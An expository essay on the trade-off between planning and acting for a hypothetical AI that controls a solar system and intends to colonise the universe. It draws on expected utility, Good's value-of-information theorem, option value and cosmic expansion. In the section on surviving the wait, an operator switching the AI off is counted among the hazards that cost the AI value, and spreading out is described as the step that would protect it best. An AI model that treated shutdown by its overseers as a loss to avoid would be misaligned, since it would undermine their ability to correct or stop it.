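# When a powerful AI should plan and when it should act

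## What does it mean for an AI to plan before it acts?

An AI system with a long-term goal and the means to pursue it can spend time working out what to do, or it can start acting. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied this trade-off since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in small settings, such as a chess player with the clock running or a robot with a limited battery. The trade-off looks different for a system powerful enough to shape the long-run future, because its mistakes may last and it may have a great deal of time to think before it acts.

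An imaginary AI controls the industry of an entire solar system, and its goal is to fill as much of the reachable universe as it can with something valuable. It has no rival and faces no urgent threat. It has a workable design for a probe that can travel to another star, build copies of itself from the material there and send them onward. The AI can launch these probes now, or it can spend a century studying the matter first. The engineering may be feasible. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that colonising the whole reachable universe would be a relatively simple task for a civilisation that already spans the stars.

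### Planning, acting and the point between them

*Planning*, in the broad sense used here, means using time and resources to predict, compare and improve courses of action before committing to one. *Acting* means spending resources directly on achieving the goal. Computer scientists often use "planning" more narrowly. *Introduction* (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025), the opening chapter of a recent textbook, describes planning as choosing and organising actions that can achieve a goal, and treats learning about the world as a separate function. The lecture slides *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) divide planning into prediction and search. The planner uses a model to predict what each action would do, then searches possible sequences of actions for a good one. A century of study would include learning as well as prediction and search, so the broad sense fits this case better.

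An AI is planning when it uses resources to improve its choice, even if doing so changes the world. An AI that studies interstellar travel for a century will build telescopes and fly test craft, and it may take an asteroid apart to make more computers. These projects count as planning because the system undertakes them to choose better, not to fill the universe with anything. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's *Automated Planning and Acting* draws the line differently. It does not count pure computation as action, because adding two and three changes nothing in the outside world, and by that standard all physical work would be acting.

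A *planning phase* is a period in which a system puts most of its effort into planning and holds back large commitments. It ends at the *switch point*, when the system moves resources from planning to acting. The move may be sudden (every launcher fires in the same week) or gradual (a few probes go to nearby stars, then more).

Robots rarely have a planning phase in this strong sense. Ghallab and colleagues write that an actor will do all of its deliberation in advance "only in exceptional circumstances". One of their reasons is that small mistakes and second attempts are often less trouble than thorough modelling. In their example, a hotel guest heading to his room after breakfast finds on the stairs that he has left his key on the table and goes back for it, which is less trouble than working out the whole trip beforehand.

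A launch is harder to undo. An *irreversible action* is one that the system cannot undo later, or can undo only with great difficulty, and launching a self-copying probe comes close to being one. If the probe had a flaw, the system could send a correction by radio, which travels faster than the probe. But it could not recover the energy used in the launch, and the signal would not help if the flaw were in the part of the probe that accepts corrections. By the time the signal arrived, the probe might also have made copies with the same flaw. So the robotics argument for thinking on the move does not automatically apply to this case, though it might still apply if the system can find a first step that is easy to reverse.

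### Whether to wait, and for how long

The century of study raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a planning phase is worth having at all, and when it should end. The two are clearly distinct in a small model from work on interstellar travel.

Suppose that spacecraft keep getting faster. A probe that leaves today may then arrive after one that leaves later, a problem that Andrew Kennedy named the incentive trap. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) summarises Kennedy's result of 2006. Let $t$ be the time spent waiting and $\tau(t)$ the travel time for a probe that leaves at $t$. The total time until arrival is

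$$T(t) = t + \tau(t),$$

and if speeds grow exponentially, this total has a minimum.

In an invented example, a trip takes 1,000 years with today's engines, and speeds double every 50 years. A probe that leaves now arrives in year 1,000, while one that leaves after a century arrives in year 350. Each further year of waiting delays the launch by a year but shortens the trip by about 1.4 per cent, so waiting makes the probe arrive sooner as long as the trip would take more than about 72 years. The trip falls to that length after roughly 190 years, and a probe that leaves then arrives in about year 262. If the system waits for 300 years instead, its probe arrives in about year 316.

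So a wait of 300 years is far better than no wait, but still more than a century too long. Showing that a planning phase is worthwhile doesn't settle when the system should switch from planning to acting. Likewise, showing that the 300th year of study was a waste doesn't establish that the system should have launched at the start.

A more pessimistic version of this idea is that a later probe will always overtake the one that has just left. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls this the incessant obsolescence postulate and notes that it has not been proved. The same paper accepts that there is an optimum launch time, after which waiting longer no longer brings an earlier arrival. The speed of light guarantees such a time in any case, because it limits how fast later probes can travel. If probes reach a fifth of light speed within a few decades,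 as the Breakthrough Starshot project proposes, later ones can be at most five times faster. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* also points out that the growth laws behind Kennedy's calculation break down as speeds approach that of light.

Kennedy's model measures everything in years to arrival, but the AI in the opening case cares about more than arriving early, so a more general description of its position needs two quantities. *Plan quality* is the expected share of the attainable value that the best plan found so far would secure. The *loss rate* is the fraction of attainable value that the system loses per unit of time by delaying action. Suppose that today's best plan would secure 40 per cent of the attainable value, that a century of study would raise this to 50 per cent, and that the loss rate is 0.01 per cent a year. Waiting a century then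 loses about 1 per cent of the attainable value, and the better plan secures half of the remaining 99 per cent, which is 49.5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for launching at once.

These numbers are made up, and a loss rate of 1 per cent a year would reverse the comparison. The online reference entry *astronomical waste* describes the resources actually lost each year on a cosmic scale as small compared with the total available.

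### Expected utility

"Value" and "expected share" both lean on a standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average. List the outcomes that the act might have, give each a number (its utility) for how good or how preferred it is, multiply each number by the probability that the act leads to that outcome, and add up:

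$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The theory recommends the act with the highest total. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker is deciding whether to bring an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

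### Three things that planning can improve

The umbrella case involves a list of acts, a set of probabilities and a set of utilities, and planning can work on any of the three.

Planning can improve the *means to a fixed goal*. The walker remembers a light waterproof jacket, which she rates at 9 in any weather because it keeps her dry and leaves her hands free. Her beliefs about the rain and her tastes haven't changed, but she now has an option that is better than the other two. For the AI, a faster engine or a better order in which to visit the stars would be this kind of improvement.

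Planning can improve an agent's *beliefs about the world*. If the walker checks a forecast and the chance of rain drops from 0.6 to 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 6, and her best choice changes. The AI might measure how much dust lies along the route, or look for signs that somebody already lives at the destination. Ghallab and colleagues also count this as deliberation, which they take to include acquiring predictive models as well as reasoning with them.

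Planning can also improve *the understanding of the goal itself*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reruns the umbrella case with different utilities: 4 for dry and burdened, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. The order of preference stays the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the better choice is now to leave it. To choose well, the walker has to know how much she prefers one outcome to another, not just which one she prefers. An AI whose goal is "something valuable" is much worse off, because it may not even have the order right. Better engines would not help it decide whether a galaxy of simple pleasures ranks above a single planet of rich and complicated lives.

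Errors about the goal are also harder to catch than engineering errors such as a faulty engine design, which testing can reveal. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, an essay about how much value might depend on getting difficult philosophy right, observes that no empirical feedback seems possible on such questions, and that one mistake in a long chain of reasoning could waste an enormous amount of potential value. This worry motivates proposals for a long reflection, in which a secure civilisation works out what it values before taking irreversible steps on a cosmic scale.

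Understanding a goal better is different from replacing it with another, but an observer can find the two hard to tell apart. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) distinguishes computations that improve an agent's knowledge of outcomes and their probabilities from computations that change what the agent finds desirable. Its example of the second kind is Aesop's fox, which cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox becomes more content without learning anything about the grapes. If a system spent a century on its goal and concluded that the easiest outcome to produce was also the best, there would be reason to suspect that it, too, had changed what it wanted. Expected utility theory takes utilities as given, so it has no formula for determining which of the two has happened.

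Planning may also help when the plan is not followed. *How Planning Helps* quotes Eisenhower's line that plans are useless but planning is essential, and applies it to the long-term future of the world, where detailed plans look least useful. The paper suggests that planning makes later trial and error work better. If so, judging a planning phase only by the quality of its plan would underestimate its benefit, because some of that benefit appears only once the system is acting and has to adapt.

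### Why an ideal reasoner would not have this problem

Now suppose that the AI could do any computation instantly and without using any resources. As soon as it considered the launch, it would have the best plan that its evidence supports. Thinking for another hour could not improve the plan, so waiting in order to think would only waste time.

An ideal reasoner might still lack evidence. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility given the information it has so far, which does not require omniscience. Even such an agent couldn't work out how much dust lies on the way to a star by thinking alone, so it might delay the launches to do a survey. But it would treat the survey as another possible act and see immediately whether its expected utility was higher than that of launching,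 so it would never face the problem of whether to keep *thinking*.

No real system is in this position. Choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time, so Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A program can still eventually return the choice that would have been right when it began. Their example is a chess program that finds the correct move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, by which time the move is useless. Sezener adds that thinking and acting often draw on the same time and energy. The AI with a solar system at its disposal, for example, cannot power its launchers with the sunlight that runs its computers.

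In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent maximising expected utility should account for the time and effort it spends deliberating. This is the right general approach, but it creates a new problem because deciding how much to think, which computer scientists call metareasoning, also takes time and effort.

The classical theory makes other idealisations besides free computation. The economist Herbert Simon objected that it needs a chooser who can represent every relevant future state of the world. As Hertwig and Kozyreva recount, he thought it belonged in Platonic heaven and not in the real world. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, even Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, held that it is valid only in a "small world", where you can always look before you leap. In a large world, some decisions can't be made until they arise. Interstellar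 settlement looks like a large world. If it is, the AI can't learn everything it would like to know before launching, however long it plans.

### What the answer depends on

The opening case fixed some conditions by stipulation and left others blank. Four of them do most of the work.

How long a system should plan before acting depends partly on how strongly its goal favours earlier results over later ones. A common way to express this preference is a discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the system multiplies a result's value for each year of delay. At 0.99 a year, a result a century away counts for about 37 per cent of the same result today, so a century of study before acting would lose most of the result's value. At 0.9999, it counts for about 99 per cent, so the same delay would lose almost none of it.

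The AI in this case also had no rivals. If there were a competitor in the next solar system, the AI could lose the stars as well as time by waiting. It might then launch sooner in case the competitor launched first, which game theorists call pre-emption.

How much a system should plan before acting also depends on how far it can reverse its first steps. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) describes strategies that people and institutions use to avoid weighing up every case afresh. Some require a lot of work before the decision, and a century of study is an extreme example. Another strategy is to take small steps, which suits a system that can send one probe, watch what happens and change course. It works much less well if the first probe starts copying itself on arrival, because that is harder to reverse.

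Last, the answer depends on how quickly further thinking improves the plan. Programs called anytime algorithms can stop at any moment and return better results the longer they run. Russell and Subramanian mention game-playing programs that search one move deep, then two, then three, and always have a move ready. An engineer can plot the quality of such a program's results against the time spent and see where the curve flattens. The AI could perhaps estimate a similar curve for probe design from its record of past engineering projects. It has no such record for deciding what the stars are for, where a thousand years of thought might bring steady progress, or nothing for 999 years and then an insight that overturns the whole plan.

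## What does a powerful AI lose by waiting?

The comparison between launching at once and studying for a century used an invented loss rate of 0.01 per cent a year. Cosmologists can estimate the real rate at which galaxies drift out of reach, and it is about half a million times smaller. But waiting can lead to far larger losses in other ways. Something may destroy or change the AI before it acts, or its goal may give less weight to later results.

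### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Gravity holds our galaxy and 54 neighbours together in the Local Group, but the expansion of space is carrying everything beyond the group further away from us. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, this expansion is accelerating. A probe that leaves later has further to go, and some galaxies are already so far away that even light leaving today will never reach them.

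Let $a(t)$ be the scale of space at time $t$ relative to its scale today, and let $c$ be the speed of light. Measured on a map of the universe as it is now, light that leaves today can eventually travel

$$R_{max} = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c}{a(t)}\,dt.$$

Because $a(t)$ eventually grows exponentially, this distance is finite even though the light travels forever. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years and calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the radius as a limited travel distance that anything time-consuming uses up. A century of planning would use up 100 light years.

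The reachable region has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume varies with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about three divided by 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A million-year delay loses about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and a billion-year delay loses about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group is still reachable. The proportions are much the same for any travel speed above 2 per cent of light speed.

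At this rate, a very small improvement in the plan would justify a long delay. If today's best plan would secure 40 per cent of the attainable value, a century of study would only have to raise that to 40.0000008 per cent to make up for the lost galaxies. Ord (2020) therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste" in *The precipice*.

Stars also burn while the AI thinks. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a year of delay wastes about one ten-billionth of its lifetime output. Even this overstates the loss if the AI can get energy from matter in other ways. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a typical star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its life. According to Ord, dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7 per cent of its mass into light, about eighty times as much.

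All of these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports survey results suggesting that it may not, and a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. The evidence is mixed. *'The dream has come true'*, Live Science's account of the six-year Dark Energy Survey, reports that the two leading models fit the expansion data equally well. If dark energy weakens but the expansion keeps accelerating, Ord expects roughly the same limits. If the acceleration stops, the limit on reachable galaxies disappears, and waiting no longer puts any of them out of reach. A collapse would set a deadline instead, but if it were ten billion years away, a year of planning would use only a ten-billionth of the time left.

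How much value an AI loses along with these resources also depends on what it wants. An AI that wants to fill the universe with something loses value roughly in proportion to the galaxies it can no longer reach. An AI that cares only about its home galaxy might still want distant matter, for example to build computers that work on problems at home, but it gains nothing from colonies too far away to send anything back. Olson calculates that such colonies could make up as much as seven-eighths of the final volume, so one part in 5 billion may overstate the value this AI loses by waiting a year.

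### Lives per second and shares per year

The same loss looks very different in absolute terms. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies around our own, could support. He assumed 10<sup>13</sup> stars, each powering computers that perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and took 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second as enough to simulate a human brain. That gives

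$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

minds at any one time, or about 10<sup>38</sup> lives per century. Each second of delay therefore forgoes about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. Even if Bostrom allows only biological humans, ten billion to a star, the figure is more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed, because delay loses a tiny share of the future while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He claimed that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

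Galaxies last for billions of years. If we take one billion as a low figure and suppose that value builds up evenly over that time, each year of delay loses a billionth of the total, so it takes 10 million years to lose 1 per cent. When success is less certain, raising its chance by one percentage point justifies a longer delay. Going from 50 to 51 per cent increases expected value by a fiftieth, which offsets a delay of almost 20 million years.

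This calculation assumes that a delay doesn't change when civilisation ends. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord shows that the effect of a delay depends heavily on this assumption. If something external sets the end date, such as stars burning out, a year's delay replaces a year at the final level of value with an extra year at today's level. If the end comes from the civilisation's own development, such as the invention of a dangerous technology, the delay also postpones the end by a year. In Ord's simplest model, the delay then loses no value and adds a year at today's level.

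Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has roughly estimated that delay loses a billionth of the value per year. This matches the rate in Bostrom's calculation and is five times Ord's rate for cosmic expansion. Even at this rate, a century of planning would lose only one ten-millionth of the value.

### Surviving the wait

These estimates assume that the AI will still be there at the end of the planning phase, with the same goal. The *hazard* is the yearly chance that something destroys, disables or alters it before it acts. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, and compare it with a resource loss of one in a billion:

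$$\frac{0.001}{0.000000001} = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

If the AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, one year of that risk reduces expected value by about as much as the resources lost over a million years. The AI's chance of failing before it launched anything would be 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

Under these conditions, Bostrom's trade would justify a much shorter delay. Suppose further planning would raise the chance of a successful launch from 90 to 91 per cent. That improvement is worth a delay of about 11 million years at an annual loss of one part in a billion, but only about 11 years at an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent.

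The 0.1 per cent is invented, and there is no track record for estimating the real figure for such a system. But the real figure would have to be extremely low before lost galaxies became the main concern. Even an AI with a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million years unchanged would face a risk of about one in 100 million a year, fifty times Ord's rate for cosmic expansion.

Destruction is the most obvious hazard, but an operator might also switch the AI off, or a fault might leave it unable to launch. The AI's goal could also change, which is harder to notice. Ord raises the possibility that a civilisation's values could drift over long periods until its aims are very different from the original ones. The same could happen to an AI that spends a century reconsidering its goal, and the original goal might then be no better served than if the AI had been destroyed. A rival could also take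 the stars first, but rivals react to each other's timing, so a fixed yearly rate describes that danger poorly.

Some hazards may be beyond anyone's control. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) considers whether our universe might be unstable, in which case a bubble of destruction could reach us without warning at almost the speed of light. If the paper's speculative argument is right, the chance of this is more than one in a hundred billion a year. That lower bound is a twentieth of the yearly loss from cosmic expansion, so unless the true chance is much higher, this hazard adds little to the loss from a century's delay.

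Only risks that build up over time count against waiting. Waiting doesn't raise the chance that a probe's design contains a fatal flaw, for example, and further study may lower it. An AI can also make itself safer early in a planning phase, which would lower the risk for the rest of that phase. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to have reduced such dangers to a minimum. But Ord points out that a civilisation spread over many independent settlements is much harder to destroy than one in a single place. So an AI that keeps everything in one solar system while it plans may be putting off the step that would protect it best.

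### Goals that cannot wait

Even a perfectly safe AI would lose by waiting if its goal favoured early results. A discount of 1 per cent a year is ten million times as large as a resource loss of one in a billion, and a discount of 0.01 per cent is still 100,000 times as large.

For small yearly rates, the three kinds of loss simply add up. If $r$ is the rate of resource loss, $h$ the hazard and $\delta$ the discount rate, the share of value that remains after waiting $T$ years is about

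$$e^{-(r+h+\delta)T}.$$

The largest rate dominates the sum, as the delay needed to lose 1 per cent at each rate makes clear:

| Source of loss | Yearly rate | Delay that loses 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic expansion (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Delay in general (Christiano) | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Hazard (invented) | 0.1 per cent | 10 years |
| Discounting (invented) | 1 per cent | 1 year |

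Ord distinguishes discounting the future because it may never arrive from discounting it because one simply prefers to have things sooner. The risk that it never arrives is already part of $h$, so $\delta$ should include only the preference. Otherwise the AI would count the same loss twice. Ord rejects that preference when judging humanity's future, partly because there are strong moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live. But that is an ethical view, and an AI might still have a goal that favors getting things sooner.

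Sandberg and colleagues give some reasons to expect advanced civilisations to be patient. Impatient civilisations may never begin projects as slow as interstellar travel, so those that act on the largest scales would tend to be patient. An advanced civilisation might also slow down its thinking or hibernate so that a long wait seems short. This would help an AI only if its goal discounts by the time the AI experiences. If the goal discounts by calendar years, the AI would do better to think faster and finish planning sooner.

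An AI can lose by waiting even if its goal has no explicit discount rate, because the goal may concern things that exist now and may not last. An AI asked to cure the patients in a particular hospital gains nothing from finding a perfect treatment after they have died. Bostrom made a similar point about ethics: if what matters is the welfare of people already alive, preventing extinction is still important, but so is getting the benefits of technology to those people in time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers the arrival of advanced AI from this point of view. Bostrom estimated that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, so a century of planning would come too late for nearly all of them, even if few galaxies receded out of reach in the meantime.

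### A colder universe

Waiting might also bring a direct benefit. Sandberg and colleagues proposed the *aestivation hypothesis* to explain why we see no aliens. Aestivation is sleeping through a hot summer, and the hypothesis is that advanced civilisations may be dormant until the universe cools, because computation will take less energy then.

The argument rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

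$$E_{min} = kT\ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a physical constant. A computer can avoid many erasures by working reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor roughly 10<sup>30</sup> times colder, so the same energy could pay for up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures. By this estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would then support more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. Ord cautions that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures, in which case the gain would be much smaller.

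Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives the AI no reason to delay its probes, because the civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues describe expand to secure raw materials before they go dormant. It would, however, make planning now look wasteful, since the energy used to erase one bit today could erase vastly more bits later.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject even this. They say the argument assumes that a computer must dump its waste entropy (roughly, disorder) into the background radiation, when today's universe has plenty of other places to put it. For example, a civilisation with a hot store of matter and a cold one can run an engine on the temperature difference and use it to erase bits, moving the entropy into the colder store. This can continue until the two temperatures are equal. The number of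 bits it can erase depends on how far the stores are from equilibrium at the start, whatever the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

Bennett and colleagues agree that a civilisation could perform more erasures by waiting for a colder sky once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. They also warn that their simple model leaves out features of the real universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions. But if they are right, an AI that still has usable matter within reach gains nothing by postponing its computation, and the cooling sky gives it another reason to take control of that matter early.

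## What can further planning improve?

If the AI's goal is fixed, planning can improve only its means and its beliefs about the world. In this example, the AI has one probe design, which it thinks is sound with probability 0.7 and flawed with probability 0.3. A launch is irreversible. Launching is worth +10 if the design is sound and −10 if it is flawed, because flawed probes would ruin material that better ones could have used. Not launching is worth 0.

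Launching now has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the AI first finds out whether the design is sound, and launches only if it is, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Waiting to find out is therefore worthwhile if the wait itself reduces expected utility by less than 3.

### Why free information should not hurt

I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. If an agent can make a relevant observation for free, observing before choosing never has a lower expected utility than choosing straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage, but Good's three-page note made the theorem famous.

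The proof is short. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $A_j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of the observation. Choosing now is worth

$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

An agent that looks first will see some result $E_k$, replace each $P(H_i)$ with $P(H_i \mid E_k)$, and take the act that is then best. It doesn't know in advance which result it will see, so looking first is worth

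$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}.$$

Now define $f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$. This is the part of act $A_j$'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is $E_k$. An agent that chooses now must take the same act in all of those cases, while an agent that looks first can take a different act for each result. The theorem then comes down to

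$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

The launch case shows why this holds. Each row below is an act, and each column is something that the study might find:

| | Design is sound | Design is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | +7 | −3 | 4 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in each column | +7 | 0 | 7 |

Picking the best entry in each column gives a total at least as high as sticking to one row. The totals are equal only if one act is best whatever the result, and then the observation doesn't change the choice.

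Information can also make a bad bet worth taking. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example in which two horses are equally likely to win, and a bet on either one gains $1 or loses $2, so it is best not to bet. One horse has a three-quarters chance of winning in the rain, and the other has the same chance in sunshine. After an accurate weather forecast, betting on the horse that the weather favors has an expected payoff of 25 cents.

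### When the theorem fails

The proof is valid, but *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the proof's conclusion "clearly false" because some of the premises often fail. The most obvious of these is that gathering the information uses no resources. A century-long survey of interstellar dust uses time and materials, and it may leave the AI with fewer or less valuable options than it had at the start.

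The theorem also assumes that observing something doesn't change it or affect how anyone else behaves. If buyers know that a seller has had her used car inspected, they may suspect that she is selling it because of what the mechanic found. She might have got a better price if she had skipped the inspection. Similarly, an AI that flies a test probe reveals something about the probe's design to anyone watching.

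Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will update correctly, by moving from $P(H_i)$ to $P(H_i \mid E_k)$ when it learns $E_k$. Neth argues that a rational agent shouldn't be certain of this, because it is an empirical question. A person might have a stroke, for example, and update incorrectly. Even an agent that never makes a mistake can have good reason to think that it might, and can then be right to refuse free information.

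Suppose that in the launch case, the AI has a probability $p$ of reading the study's result backwards, and so launching a flawed design or holding back a sound one. Reading the result correctly is worth 7 and reading it backwards is worth −3, so the study is worth $7 - 10p$. If $p$ is above 0.3, this is less than the 4 that the AI gets by launching now. The AI can't plan to ignore a misleading conclusion, because once it has misread the result, it will believe the wrong answer.

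An agent may also lack exact probabilities. If the AI can only estimate that the design has between a 40 and a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the proof does not apply, because it requires a single $P$. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not extend to such imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how to act on them.

### Thinking is different from observing

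The AI could test its design by flying a probe, or it could use the physics it already knows to calculate whether the probe would survive. Only the flight would give it new evidence, because in calculating, the AI would just work out what follows from the evidence it has.

Sezener illustrates the difference with a robot preparing to hit a tennis ball. The robot can reduce its uncertainty by collecting more sensor data on the ball's position and speed, or by running its physics model further into the future on the data it already has. Both may improve the shot, but Good's theorem covers only collecting more data.

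Standard probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Uncertainty* (Bloom and Demski) gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 10<sup>100</sup>). A probability of one half seems sensible, but the rules of logic already determine the answer, so a perfectly coherent agent would have to assign either 1 or 0. Working out the digit could never change that agent's choice, and the theorem would hold trivially. A real AI that assigns one half doesn't meet the theorem's premises, so the proof can't show that the calculation would help it.

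Torsell explains that Good partly extended his result by counting a look at one's own records as a kind of observation, which is worth making as long as it takes practically no time or resources. But an AI can read every line of its records without noticing that two lines together imply that the probe will break up.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, try to build a decision theory for reasoners like this. They represent one state of mind by several sets of probabilities, each for a different kind of choice, so that obvious logical facts become available in batches as the agent's attention shifts. Sezener takes a simpler approach and treats each computation as a noisy measurement of how good an action is. A result like Good's then holds for thinking too, provided that the agent's expectations about its own thinking are coherent:

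$$E[\text{estimate after the computation}] = \text{estimate now}.$$

If the AI expects another hour of thought to raise its estimate of how good a plan is, it should raise the estimate now. A biased reasoner fails to do this. Suppose the AI spends the hour looking only for arguments in favour of one plan. It will probably end up more confident in that plan, however good the plan is, and may choose it over a better one that it examined less. So more thinking can make a choice worse, even if the extra hour has no other downside.

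### The value of keeping a choice open

In the launch case, finding out first is worth 3 only because the AI can't recall its probes. If it could cancel a launch without loss, it could launch today, discover any flaw and cancel, which would also be worth 7.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed this problem for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A planner who leaves the land alone this year can still develop it next year, when she may know more about what it is worth wild or developed. If she develops it now, she gives up that choice. The value of keeping the choice is the *option value*, and she should count its loss against developing, even if she is not averse to risk.

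Henry called this the irreversibility effect. A planner who replaces each uncertain payoff with its average will make irreversible choices too readily. In the launch case, the average of +4 is not a good enough reason to launch, because the AI could get 7 by finding out first.

That comparison assumes that the AI will learn the truth. Suppose instead that its study gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, whether the design is sound or flawed. If the AI launches only after a favourable verdict, its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 5, so the study is worth 1 instead of 3. If the study is right only 70 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing, because even after an unfavourable verdict the design is as likely to be sound as flawed, and launching has the same expected utility as holding back.

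Waiting can also close off options, since a fault may destroy the AI before it launches anything. So irreversibility is a reason to wait only if launching would close off more options than waiting would, and the AI can expect to learn something useful in the meantime.

### A faster probe is worth a long wait

The physics of intergalactic travel gives some idea of how much research might gain. Armstrong and Sandberg considered a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams that travels to another galaxy and stops there. A fixed launcher at home, such as a magnetic gun, can supply the speed. Stopping is harder, because the probe has to carry its own braking fuel. The relativistic rocket equation gives the speed that a rocket can shed:

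$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\left(\frac{I_{sp}}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right),$$

where $m_0$ is the mass before braking, $m_1$ is the mass after it, and $I_{sp}$ measures how much push the engine gets from its fuel. The logarithm makes speed very expensive. A fission rocket needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes to stop the 30-gram machine from half the speed of light, and about 32 million tonnes to stop it from 80 per cent. To stop it from 99 per cent, the rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter.

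Each type of engine therefore has a practical top speed, which determines how many galaxies its probes can reach before cosmic expansion puts the rest out of range:

| Braking engine | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass at launch | Reach (billion light years) | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million |
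| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

The size of the machine matters much more than the supply of energy. If the AI took Mercury apart and built a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which Armstrong and Sandberg estimate would take about 31 years, it could power the whole fusion launch in six hours. But with a 500-tonne machine, their conservative upper limit, the same launch would take 11,400 years, so research that made the machine smaller could save far more time than it used.

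In 2013, Stuart Armstrong used the figures on speed to argue that a civilisation should take its time before expanding. Setting aside the risk of disaster, he estimated that waiting would lose slightly more than one galaxy a year. This is lower than Ord's figure because Armstrong counted fewer galaxies overall. A million-year delay would lose roughly a million galaxies, whereas moving from fission to fusion would gain 646 million, and from fusion to antimatter another 3.4 billion.

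Speed matters so much because a typical probe flies for billions of years, and extra speed helps for the whole journey, while an earlier launch gives only a fixed head start. Armstrong claimed that even a 0.1 per cent increase in speed would be worth a million-year wait. This seems right if the aim is to reach as many galaxies as possible. The distance a probe can reach grows roughly in proportion to its speed, and the number of galaxies within that distance grows roughly with its cube, so 0.1 per cent more speed adds about 0.3 per cent more galaxies. A million-year delay loses only about 0.02 per cent of them.

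More efficient engines are one way to gain speed. Armstrong also mentioned better shielding and new ways to brake, such as using the target galaxy's gravity or gas. He advised doing the research slowly and then travelling extremely fast once it was time to leave.

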